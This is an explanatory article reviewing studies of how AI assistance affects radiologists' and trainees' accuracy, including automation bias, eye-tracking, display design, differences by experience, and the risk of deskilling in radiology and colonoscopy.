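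Experience may also protect readers from being misled by the AI's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23% of readings with AI and 63% without it. The very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings either way. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. In Nottingham, however, long experience did not prevent the fall in sensitivity when the AI missed a cancer.

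### How marks change the search

Taib and colleagues tracked the readers' eyes to see whether they were searching differently. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without. In cases with a false alarm, fixations shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Where the AI was right, the readers' fixations did not change. AuntMinnie links the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract and the team's statement in Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, both link them to the false alarms.

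These differences are tiny. Over a 30-second reading, 0.03 fewer fixations per second adds up to about one fewer fixation. That alone seems unlikely to make readers miss so many more cancers. They may also have looked in different places or taken less notice of what they saw.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 12 Dutch screening radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The radiologists read the mammograms both with and without an AI that marks and scores suspicious regions.

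| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Share of the breast that the gaze covered | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time looking at the area with the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Time until the first look at that area | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Total reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |

With AI, the radiologists distinguished women with cancer from the others more accurately, as measured by AUC. They also searched less of the breast and spent longer looking at the cancers. These three changes were statistically significant, but the other differences could be due to chance.

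The radiologists didn't reach the cancers any sooner with AI, possibly because they chose when to switch on its marks. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, a summary of the study, reports that they tended to look over more of the breast before switching the marks on and then concentrated on the marked regions. Much of the benefit may have come from looking longer at something they would have found anyway. If so, recognition and decision errors should have fallen more than search errors, but the study found no significant change in any of the three.

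The AI's marks draw the radiologist's gaze to certain regions and away from the rest of the breast, which could explain both the gains in the Dutch study and the losses in Nottingham. If the AI has marked the cancer, the radiologist spends the extra time on the right area. The cancer gets less attention if the AI has marked nothing or the wrong place.

Scores can affect the decision in a similar way. In *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Jessie Gommers said that low scores probably reassured the radiologists and high scores prompted a second look. Reassurance from a low score saves time and improves accuracy if the woman is healthy, but it makes the radiologist more likely to miss a cancer if she has one.

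Other research on visual search supports this explanation. *The message matters* describes an "over-reliance effect" in earlier experiments with computer-aided detection. People missed fewer cancers when the software marked them correctly, but when it failed to mark a cancer, they missed more than people who had no software. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) connects such cues to a tendency to stop searching too soon. Still, the Dutch and Nottingham studies used different software and mammograms, so explaining both with the same mechanism is partly a guess.

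### Can a better display prevent these errors?

Bernstein and colleagues presented the same made-up AI results in three ways. In one session, they told the radiologists that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. In another, they said it would be deleted. In the last, they again told them the result would stay in the file, and a box appeared around the suspicious area whenever the result was "Abnormal".

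| | Readings that missed a cancer labelled "Normal" | Readings that ordered a scan after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists made the fewest errors with the box, but it's not obvious why. The box appeared only on X-rays with the label "Abnormal", so none of the cancers in the first column had one. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images let the radiologists put more effort into the images without a box. A simpler explanation is that the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already read the same X-rays three times.

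The sample is also very small. Five radiologists each read four cancers per session, which gives 20 readings, so the difference between 33.0% and 20.7% is two or three readings.

Deleting the AI's result from the record slightly reduced radiologists' errors when the AI raised a false alarm, but the difference for cancers the AI missed could be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists are reluctant to disagree with an AI when the disagreement is recorded. None of the participants could be sued over these X-rays, so the effect might be stronger in a hospital.

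Hospitals can also change when the AI's output appears. In an experiment in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, some participants saw the software's marks from the start, while others saw them only after searching the mammogram. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms, but they missed 11% of the cancers that the software marked correctly, compared with 6% for those who saw the marks from the start.

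The Milan experiment is less encouraging. Radiologists who read the mammogram before seeing a wrong AI grade still changed a correct answer to match it in 34% of cases. When the grade came first, they followed it in 36%. The two results may be compatible. Searching first means a radiologist looks at the image before the AI's marks can narrow the search, but it doesn't stop them from changing their mind about what they saw.

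### How radiologists can undervalue the AI and still be misled

The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggested that radiologists give an AI's evidence too little weight. The Dutch study suggests the same. In AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe notes that the AI alone outperformed the radiologists using it, and says they apparently could have trusted it more. This seems to conflict with the evidence that radiologists follow an AI when it is wrong.

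There is no real conflict, because a radiologist can trust an AI too little on average and still be misled when it's wrong. Suppose a radiologist calls women back if they think the probability of cancer is 25% or more, and always moves a quarter of the way towards the AI's estimate:

- A healthy woman's mammogram looks suspicious, and the radiologist puts the probability at 40%. The AI's estimate is 5%. The radiologist moves to about 31% and calls her back unnecessarily. Moving halfway would have brought the estimate down to 22.5% and spared her the tests.
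- Another woman has cancer, and the radiologist puts the probability at 30%. The AI has missed the cancer, and its estimate is again 5%. The radiologist moves to about 24% and sends her home. Without the AI, they would have called her back.

The radiologist gives the AI the same modest weight in both cases, which is too little for its correct reading to help the healthy woman but enough for its wrong reading to harm the woman with cancer. To avoid both mistakes, the radiologist would have to know when the AI is wrong, and a radiologist who knew that would have little need for the AI.

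If an AI is usually right, it makes sense to take its output seriously, but even readers who give it the right weight will make some extra errors when it's wrong. The fall in sensitivity in Nottingham therefore shows that the AI influenced the readers, but doesn't prove that they trusted it too much. To demonstrate automation bias, researchers have to compare the losses when the AI is wrong with the gains when it's right.

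*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns about both over-reliance on AI and the tendency to reject its advice. Training radiologists to be more sceptical may reduce over-reliance but worsen the tendency to reject advice.

### From the test set to ordinary work

The AI was wrong about 47% of the mammograms in Nottingham, 30% of those in the Milan study and 30% of the last 40 in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. In the chest X-ray experiment, it was wrong about 13% of cases. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the error rate in the Dratsch experiment was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. He treats that experiment and the Nottingham study as signals that need further testing.

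To estimate how much the Nottingham result overstates the problem, we need to compare the share of cancers the AI missed, because only women with cancer can have a cancer missed. Suppose 10,000 women have a screening mammogram, 50 of them have cancer, and the AI misses 10 of the 50. It has missed 20% of the cancers, compared with 35% in the Nottingham test set, so the test set contained a bit less than twice as many AI misses as it should have. Using the overall error rate would make the overstatement look far larger, because those 10 misses are only 0.1% of everyone screened, while AI misses made up 23% of the test set.

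If the Nottingham percentages applied to these 10 women, radiologists would find about seven of the cancers without AI and four with it, so the AI's misses would lead them to miss three more cancers per 10,000 women. The AI's marks would make up for this if they helped radiologists find three more of the other 40 cancers, an improvement of about 8 percentage points. An improvement of that size is possible. Sánchez reports that in MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden, screening with AI found more cancers than standard screening, so any losses of this kind must have been smaller than the gains.

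When the AI does miss a cancer, radiologists in a clinic might be misled less often than those in the study, because they may miss more of these cancers even without AI. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists reading a set with many cancers had much higher sensitivity, and much lower specificity, than the original screening assessments. The Nottingham readers' unaided 71% may therefore be higher than they would achieve in ordinary screening.

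On the other hand, radiologists might rely on the AI more in a clinic. Most mammograms without a mark are normal, so they learn from daily experience that an unmarked image is safe. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna whom Hall quotes, warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI may not notice when a software update makes it worse. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of cases from its own population.

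Bernstein and colleagues also expect a larger effect in practice. Their participants were probably less tired than radiologists on a clinical shift, and the researchers say they chose cases that radiologists were likely to get right without AI. Without AI, the radiologists did usually get the four cancer cases right, but they got the eight false-alarm cases wrong about half the time.

Taib and colleagues advise manufacturers to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false alarms. They also advise against adding more marks. In their study, the median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Lowering the threshold for marking a finding would add marks, so reducing misses without slowing readers would require a more accurate model.

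## Do residents and attending radiologists gain and lose differently?

At night a resident is often the first person to read a scan, so it matters whether AI affects residents differently from attendings. There is good evidence that beginners gain the most when the AI is right, at least when they read with a strong AI. Beginners also seem to lose the most when the AI raises a false alarm, but experienced radiologists lose a lot too when it misses disease.

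### How big is the gap without AI?

The Nottingham audit of on-call reports measured the gap between residents and consultants in ordinary work, and found that consultants disagreed with about one in seven of the residents' reports. That figure reflects circumstances as well as skill, because the residents worked at night and the consultants started from an existing report. Two consultants would also sometimes disagree with each other.

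A reader study removes most of these differences by giving everyone the same images. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs Among Readers* (2025), 18 people at a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, three from each of six groups, rated the likelihood of a pneumothorax from 0 to 4 on 125 chest X-rays. Of these X-rays, 52 showed one. A month later, the same people rated the X-rays again with software from Lunit, which displays a heat map and a percentage. The software alone had an AUC of 0.965.

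| Group | AUC without AI | AUC with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified radiologists | 0.908 | 0.933 | 0.025 |
| Radiology residents, fourth year | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.039 |
| Radiology residents, first or second year | 0.777 | 0.864 | 0.087 |
| Junior doctors outside radiology | 0.711 | 0.832 | 0.121 |
| Radiographers, more than 5 years' experience | 0.840 | 0.879 | 0.039 |
| Radiographers, less than 1 year's experience | 0.607 | 0.837 | 0.230 |

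Radiographers are the staff who take the X-rays. Without AI, the fourth-year residents were already closer to the radiologists than to the junior residents.

*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) cites an earlier study of 563 emergency department X-rays. Nearly half of the pneumothoraces that qualified radiologists flagged in that study were missed by every resident from other specialties.

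Part of the gap probably comes from how residents and attendings search an image, since experts know better than beginners which areas they can skip. An AI's mark can partly make up for this by drawing a resident's attention to the right spot, but the resident still has to judge what is there. A skin fold can look like the edge of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and some junior radiographers in Kaohsiung still mistook one for a pneumothorax even with the AI's output on the screen.

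### When the AI is right

Every group in Kaohsiung improved with AI, and the least experienced readers improved most. The junior residents gained more than three times as much as the radiologists. The five groups below the radiologists did not differ significantly from one another when they used AI, although with only three people per group, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

The junior residents may have gained more because they started further behind the AI. The radiologists' AUC started 0.057 below the software's and rose by 0.025 with its help, which closed 44% of the gap. The junior residents' AUC started 0.188 below and rose by 0.087, which closed 46%. Both groups could therefore have used the AI in much the same way despite their very different gains. This calculation is rough, because a step from 0.90 to 0.93 isn't comparable with one from 0.77 to 0.80. Still, it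 suggests that a resident's large gain isn't evidence of skilful use of the AI. None of the groups did as well with the software as the software did alone.

The study has some weaknesses that could exaggerate the gains. Everyone read without AI first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, and beginners have more to learn that way. About 42% of the patients had a pneumothorax, far more than in ordinary work, and a single chest radiologist decided which patients had one.

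Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted chest radiograph interpretation enhances diagnostic confidence and standardizes diagnostic accuracy*, found a similar pattern at a hospital in Taipei. Two radiologists who don't specialise in the chest, four senior residents and six junior residents read 400 chest X-rays with and without AI, 30 days apart. The set had 100 X-rays each of lung nodules, fluid around the lung, pneumothorax and controls. With AI, the average AUC rose from 0.781 to 0.854 for nodules and from 0.896 to 0.948 for fluid.

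The junior residents gained the most. Without AI, their AUC for nodules was 7.3% below that of the two radiologists, and the AI closed that gap. But with only two radiologists, the gap would change a lot if one of them were unusually good or bad at spotting nodules. Five of the study's 11 authors also work at the AI lab of Quanta Computer, a Taiwanese technology company.

Experts can gain from AI too. AuntMinnie's *AI improves x-ray reads for rads with varying experience* describes a reader study in which sensitivity rose for chest specialists, general radiologists and residents. Consultants to Gleamer, which makes the software, ran the study with doctors at a Paris hospital. AuntMinnie's *AI enhances radiologist performance for DBT* describes a study of 3D mammograms by the University of Pennsylvania and the software firm iCAD, in which general radiologists gained the most but breast specialists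 also improved.

The least encouraging result comes from the Technical University of Munich. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes an experiment in which Lemke and colleagues (2026) gave five radiologists X-rays from 1,200 patients. The radiologists had one to six years' experience, so some were probably still in training. Each read the cases five times, once alone and once with each of four commercial AI systems, with two weeks between sessions.

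None of the four systems improved overall accuracy. In several combinations of radiologist and software, accuracy for nodules and fluid fell because the radiologist raised more false alarms. But three of the five radiologists read faster, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four of the five felt more confident.

The choice of patients may explain why the Munich readers gained nothing while the readers in Taiwan gained so much. Lemke and colleagues included patients in the order they came to the hospital, instead of picking a set with a lot of disease. Most patients in such a series don't have any given finding, so there are many chances for a false alarm and few for the AI to catch a missed diagnosis. Lemke and colleagues also used a different reference standard, the final clinical report plus CT findings when available, and such reports can contain errors.

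Some of the Munich readers also asked a senior colleague for help less often when they used certain AI systems. This saves the senior's time and does no harm if the junior's reading is right. But calling a senior is one of the main ways hospitals catch junior doctors' mistakes. If AI makes juniors more confident but no more accurate, as in this experiment, some of the calls they skip would have corrected an error.

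In all of these experiments, every reader got the same AI output. When the AI works from what the reader types, its output varies with the reader. AuntMinnie reports on a brain MRI study by Schramm and colleagues in which readers described what they saw and a language model suggested diagnoses. The researchers gave the same descriptions to three models, which were right in 79–84% of cases when a specialist in brain imaging had written the description, 72–78% when a radiology resident had, and 63–67% when a neurology or neurosurgery resident had. The less experienced readers still gained the most, but the models' suggestions were less accurate for them. A beginner who overlooks a lesion won't describe it, and a model that relies on the description can't correct the omission.

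### When the AI is wrong

A less skilled reader doesn't necessarily lose more from a wrong AI, because they have fewer correct readings to lose. Suppose that, working alone, an attending would correctly read 90 of 100 scans that the AI gets wrong, and a resident would correctly read 60. If each switches to the AI's answer on one scan in five, whether or not their own reading was right, the attending loses 18 correct readings and the resident loses 12. If the attending's rate stays at one in five, the resident loses more only by switching on more than three scans in ten.

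The aneurysm study from the previous section offers the cleanest test of whether residents defer to the AI more than attendings do, because its inexperienced and very experienced readers performed similarly without the AI. The AI's false alarms misled the inexperienced readers far more often and made no difference to the very experienced ones, though the samples were small.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents in Turkey. Ten were in their first three years, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. The residents read 15 written descriptions of fictional breast cases, each with a statement such as "AI estimated malignancy risk: 20%". Each case had two versions, one with a fitting risk figure and one with a misleading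 figure, typically about 40 percentage points away. Each resident saw only one version of each case.

| Residents who recommended the right next step | Fitting risk figure | Misleading risk figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early residents, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Early residents, cancer cases | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Advanced residents, cancer cases | 88.0% | 96.0% |

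The early residents did as well as the advanced ones on the cancer cases when the AI's figure was right, and about half as well when it was wrong. They may have been following the AI either way. When the figure was right, they recommended the right next step in 92% of the cancer cases but graded the lesion as suspicious in only 44%. In many of those cases, they seem to have recommended the right step without recognising the cancer in the description.

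The early residents did trust the AI's figure less when it was wrong, but doubting the figure isn't much use to someone who doesn't know the right answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the figure fell from 4 when it was right to 3 when it was wrong. Among the advanced residents, it fell from 5 to 1.

This experiment probably makes the advanced residents look safer than they would be in a clinic. They didn't have to find anything in an image, because the description already contained the findings. They only had to know what those findings meant, which a breast rotation teaches. Anyone who has learned the rules can easily reject a misleading figure next to a clear description of a tumour. When an AI misses a real cancer, the cancer is often faint, so the radiologist may miss it too. The experiment also had no condition without AI, so the drop from 77.3% to 45.3% combines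 the benefit of right figures with the harm of wrong ones.

Long experience did little to prevent that kind of error among the Nottingham readers, who overlooked many more of these cancers with AI than without it. Experience may protect against false alarms but not misses because an expert can recognise a harmless blood vessel in a spot the AI has marked, but has no particular spot to apply that knowledge to when the AI has marked nothing.

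### Why residents change their minds

Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, asked residents why they had changed a reading. Ten residents in Craiova, Romania, with 3 to 12 months of breast imaging experience, graded 223 breasts on the BI-RADS scale. Four weeks later they saw the same images again, with their earlier grades and a commercial AI system's output. Two breast radiologists had agreed on a reference grade for each breast.

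The residents changed 216 of their 2,230 grades. Of these changes, 131 brought them closer to the experts and 80 took them further away. The residents gave these reasons for the 216 changes:

- In 79 cases, the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked.
- In 70 cases, they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.
- In 67 cases, the reason was something else or unclear.

The difference between the first two reasons matters for trainees. Residents who look at a marked spot and see an abnormality have judged the image themselves, but those who change a grade because they trust the software have only copied its opinion, and will copy its mistakes just as readily. The published results don't show whether the changes based on trust were wrong more often.

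Overall, the residents matched the experts' exact grade in 46.6% of readings before using AI and 47.6% after, a small gain that could be chance. The gain was larger for breasts that the experts graded as suspicious enough to consider a biopsy, where it matters most to patients. The residents agreed with the experts on these in 72.0% of readings before using AI and 82.3% after, and they did not raise more false alarms at that threshold.

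The residents' confidence changed more than their grades. It rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. In 325 readings only the confidence score changed, and in 83% of those the residents gave trust in the AI over their own judgement as the reason. That figure may overstate how often they deferred to the AI, because the form offered only three reasons and a resident who felt reassured because the AI agreed with them had no better option to choose.

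The direction of the changes depended on what the AI displayed. When it reported no findings, residents lowered 67 grades and raised 12. When it reported high suspicion, they raised 63 and lowered 3. Residents were therefore influenced even when the AI reported no findings, so an abnormality the AI misses can lead a resident to miss it too. Residents changed their grades most often when they were unsure, revising 27.0% of those given with a confidence of 2 out of 5 but only 3.6% of those given with a confidence of 5.

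Cîrlig and colleagues had no group that read the images twice without AI. Some residents would have changed their minds on a second look anyway, especially after another month of training.

### Years of practice and specialist knowledge

An attending usually has more years of practice than a resident and also knows the particular task better. A large American study of screening mammograms separates these two factors, because its 60 general radiologists had a median of 19 years' experience and its 35 breast specialists had 11 (Hall, 2026, *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*). The general radiologists were the ones who gained from the AI.

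| General radiologists | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 3.76 | 4.99 |
| Women called back for more tests | 9.06% | 10.40% |
| Share of callbacks that led to a cancer diagnosis | 3.38% | 3.89% |

With AI, the specialists found 4.76 cancers per 1,000 women, but neither their detection rate nor the share of their callbacks that led to a cancer diagnosis changed significantly. The general radiologists' results work out to roughly 11 extra callbacks for each extra cancer found.

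DeepHealth, the company that sells the software, was closely involved, and the lead author, Matthew McCabe, is a data scientist there. The company's announcement, *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026), reports more than 577,000 mammograms from 109 sites. It also explains that if a radiologist didn't call a woman back but the AI flagged her mammogram as suspicious, the system sent it to another expert for review.

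A general radiologist in this study therefore had help from both an AI and, in some cases, a breast specialist. General radiologists matched specialists in the main result, but we can't tell from it how many of the additional cancers the general radiologists found themselves. They also knew about the safety check, which the researchers acknowledge may have affected how many women they called back. In an editorial that Hall quotes, two breast imaging researchers in Switzerland questioned the efficiency of the extra review, though they thought the system could widen access to specialist-level screening.

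*Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance* compared results before and after the clinics introduced the system, so anything else that changed in the clinics over that period could have contributed to the difference. The researchers also had no data on cancers that appeared between screening rounds, so they can't tell whether the radiologists missed fewer dangerous tumours or mainly found slow-growing ones earlier.

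The finding that specialists gain nothing from AI isn't settled. MedImaging's *AI helps general radiologists achieve specialist level performance in interpreting mammograms* reports that specialists also improved with AI in an earlier reader study by DeepHealth.

The Kaohsiung results also suggest that practice at a task matters more than job title. The experienced radiographers had no medical degree in radiology, but they had looked at chest X-rays for more than five years. Without AI, their AUC was 0.840, almost the same as that of the fourth-year residents. With AI, both groups' AUC rose by 0.039.

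### Does experience predict who gains?

The reader studies above compared small groups, but the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues was large enough to test whether a radiologist's background predicts how much they benefit from AI. Yu and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 140 of the experiment's radiologists across 15 findings. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who gained, either separately or in combination.

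Radiologists responded differently to the AI. Yu and colleagues measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the experts' average, on a scale from 0 to 100. They estimated that the half of the radiologists who responded best to the AI reduced their error by about 0.5 points, while the other half increased theirs by about 0.4. A radiologist's professional background didn't predict which half they were in.

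The result doesn't contradict the findings on residents, because the sample doesn't seem to have included any. Agarwal and colleagues describe the participants as professional radiologists. For the analysis, they were split into two halves, those with up to six years of experience and those with more. If skill grows quickly during training and slowly afterwards, the two halves would have been quite similar in skill, and a real effect of experience would be hard to detect.

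In the Kaohsiung figures, the junior residents gained 0.062 more than the radiologists, but the fourth-year residents gained only 0.014 more. The difference between a radiologist with four years' experience and one with twelve might be even smaller and hard to distinguish from noise, so a study of readers with a narrow range of experience could easily miss it.

Yu and colleagues also measured each radiologist's skill directly, as their average error without AI, and found that this didn't reliably predict who gained either. A narrow range is a less convincing explanation for this result, because average error varied from about 6 points for the best radiologists to about 14 for the worst. But the middle half of the radiologists were within 2 points of each other, so there may have been too few really weak readers to show a clear pattern.

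Measures of skill can also mislead. A radiologist who happens to do worse than usual without AI will look like a weak reader, and when they return to their normal level in the session with AI, the AI will seem to have helped them. Across many radiologists, this makes the weakest readers seem to gain the most even if the AI does nothing. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring skill on one set of patients and the gain from AI on another. When they used the same patients for both, they found a strong but spurious link between skill and gain. Studies that group readers by job title or years of training don't have this problem, because neither depends on how well a reader did that day.

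The effect of AI assistance depended much more on how far off the AI was in a given case than on who was reading. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the experts', the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, their error rose by 17 points, even though they were qualified radiologists.

Yu and colleagues conclude that a hospital can't use radiologists' experience alone to decide who should have AI. They suggest testing each radiologist with and without AI on cases like the hospital's own.

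### Knowing how often you are right

Martin looked for a better predictor among all 227 radiologists in the same experiment. He calculated how often each radiologist was right without AI and compared this with their average confidence. If two radiologists are both right about 90% of findings, but one has an average confidence of 90% and the other 98%, the first is better calibrated. Like Yu and colleagues, he measured these traits and the gain on different patients.

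On average, accuracy was about half a percentage point higher with AI. When Martin looked at accuracy alone, the less accurate radiologists seemed to gain slightly more, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The pattern became clearer once he took calibration into account:

- Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those who were less accurate by one standard deviation (a typical difference between radiologists) gained 0.69 percentage points more.
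- Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were better calibrated by one standard deviation gained 0.49 percentage points more.

The two effects partly offset each other, because accurate radiologists, who had less to gain, also tended to be well calibrated, which helped them gain more. If we add both effects to the average change, a radiologist one standard deviation below average in accuracy and one above average in calibration would gain about 1.7 points, while one with the opposite traits would lose about 0.7.

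The link with accuracy is the better supported of the two, though it may partly reflect how Martin defines a correct reading. Most of the findings are rare, so a radiologist can score badly by suspecting disease too often. The AI helped most in this experiment when it gave a probability close to zero, which would help such a radiologist avoid false alarms.

The link with calibration is weaker than it first appears. It was strongest among the 35 radiologists who always saw the AI on their second look at a case, and wasn't statistically significant in either of the other two versions of the experiment when each was analyzed alone. Neither link was significant when Martin restricted the analysis to 140 radiologists who may match the group Yu and colleagues used.

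Calibration might help because a radiologist who knows which of their readings are less reliable can accept the AI's advice on those and ignore it on the rest. The Romanian residents did something like this when they mostly changed the grades they had been unsure about. But Martin's main measure can't detect this ability, because it only compares average confidence with average accuracy. Someone who is 90% confident about every finding and right about 90% of them would get a perfect score without being able to tell an easy case from a hard one. Martin also tried a finer measure, which sorts readings into ten bands by confidence and checks the accuracy in each band. The link between calibration and larger gains was weaker on that measure and could have been chance.

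## Does reading with AI help or hinder a trainee's learning?

Residents often read more accurately while using AI, but that doesn't mean they are becoming better radiologists. They may be learning from the AI, or they may be relying on its answers and lose the improvement without it. Using AI could also harm their skills. *AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Trainees might also never acquire the skill, which Wu calls "never-skilling".

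To tell whether trainees have learned or are only being helped by the AI, researchers have to test them without it. In *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, 26 readers, 18 of them radiology residents, classified 68.0% of nodules correctly at the start. After studying 3,000 cases, they classified 71.2% correctly, and with an AI's help they reached 75.8%. The AI added more than the studying did, but only the 3.2-point gain from studying was an improvement in the readers' own skill.

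In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) had eight residents score the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays. The residents made smaller errors with AI, which the researchers describe as upskilling, but that doesn't show whether the residents had learned anything.

### How residents learn from their mistakes

Suppose a resident on night duty overlooks a small nodule on a chest CT and reports that the lungs are clear. In the morning, the attending adds the nodule to the report. The resident reopens the scan and realises they scrolled past that part of the lung too quickly. Weeks later, a biopsy may show whether the nodule was cancer.

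If an AI circles the nodule before the resident has looked, the report is right from the start, which is better for the patient. But the attending has nothing to correct, and the resident never finds out that they would have missed the nodule. Wu worries that trainees who get this help from the beginning will have fewer chances to struggle with difficult cases and learn why they were wrong. The attending may not notice the problem either. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that detection software can hide a trainee's lack of skill until someone removes the software.

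AI can also make the correction faster. If the resident reads the scan first and then switches the AI on, the circle appears while they still remember where they looked. Wu suggests AI could search thousands of a trainee's past readings for patterns in their mistakes, which no human teacher could do.

But the AI's corrections are sometimes wrong, and a resident who accepts them all will learn the AI's mistakes too. Residents may also get fewer corrections from people if they ask senior colleagues for help less often, as some of the Munich readers did.

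### What remains when the AI is off

In the most direct test, eight radiology residents looked for five kinds of abnormality, including pneumothorax and lung nodules, in 500 chest X-rays. They all read the first 150 without AI. The researchers then split the residents into two groups of similar skill and experience. One group practised on 200 X-rays with detection software as a second reader, while the other read the same 200 without it. Both groups then read the last 150 without the software.

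| | Practised with AI | Practised without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity during practice | 53% | 43% |
| Sensitivity afterwards, AI off | 44% | 46% |
| Specificity during practice | 94% | 90% |
| Specificity afterwards, AI off | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy during practice | 86% | 81% |
| Accuracy afterwards, AI off | 80% | 80% |

The software clearly helped while it was on, but the benefit disappeared when it was off. The experiment also found no sign of harm, though it had too few residents to rule out a small effect in either direction. Even if we treat every reading as independent, the margin of error for the final difference in sensitivity is about 5 percentage points. But a lasting gain as large as the 10 points seen during practice is unlikely. Three of the researchers worked for Gleamer, a company that sells radiology AI, so they had no obvious reason to prefer a negative result.

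The residents who practised without AI hardly improved either, so reading 200 more X-rays may just be too little practice to make a difference.

Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), participants diagnosed lung nodules, and one group had full AI assistance for only the first 15 cases. On later cases without AI, this group diagnosed 87.7% correctly, compared with 77.8% for a group that had never had AI. Another group practised with a simpler AI that highlighted the nodule and estimated the probability of cancer, but didn't point out diagnostic features. That group scored 82.4%, so pointing out the features may have helped participants learn more.

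*Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes a randomised experiment in which 12 residents learned to grade breast ultrasound images. Those who studied alone scored 38 points on average, those who learned with detection software 52, and those who learned face to face from an expert 54. Twelve residents are too few to show that the software is as good as a teacher, but learning with it seems to have been better than studying alone.

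The results for medical students are mixed. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* reports that students who trained with AI got better at identifying hip fractures, especially if they started with low scores. In a separate experiment with chest X-rays, students who used AI did no better than the control group. According to the review, this may be because the chest software was less accurate, since it looked for several findings, and because the students practised on only 15 X-rays, compared with 100 for hip fractures.

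The breadth of the task seems to explain the results better than the number of practice cases, since 15 cases were enough in *Tool and Trainer?* but 200 weren't enough for the eight residents. Practice with AI helped people judge one kind of abnormality, but not search a chest X-ray for several. A few well-marked examples may teach someone what a hip fracture looks like without making them better at searching. This explanation is only a guess, because the five experiments are small and differ in many other ways.

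These results don't show what happens to a resident who trains with AI for years, so never-skilling is a plausible worry with almost no direct evidence for or against it.

### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

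Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Given the margin of error, the fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average.

The study is observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. In January 2022, Poland suspended its screening programme for bowel cancer, and the four centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Total colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, and a busier doctor might look for less time.

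The colonoscopies done with AI give another reason for doubt. In the months after its introduction, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Yet such software raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points, according to a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. The low figure could mean that the doctors had become much worse, but it could also mean that the new patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors were more rushed.

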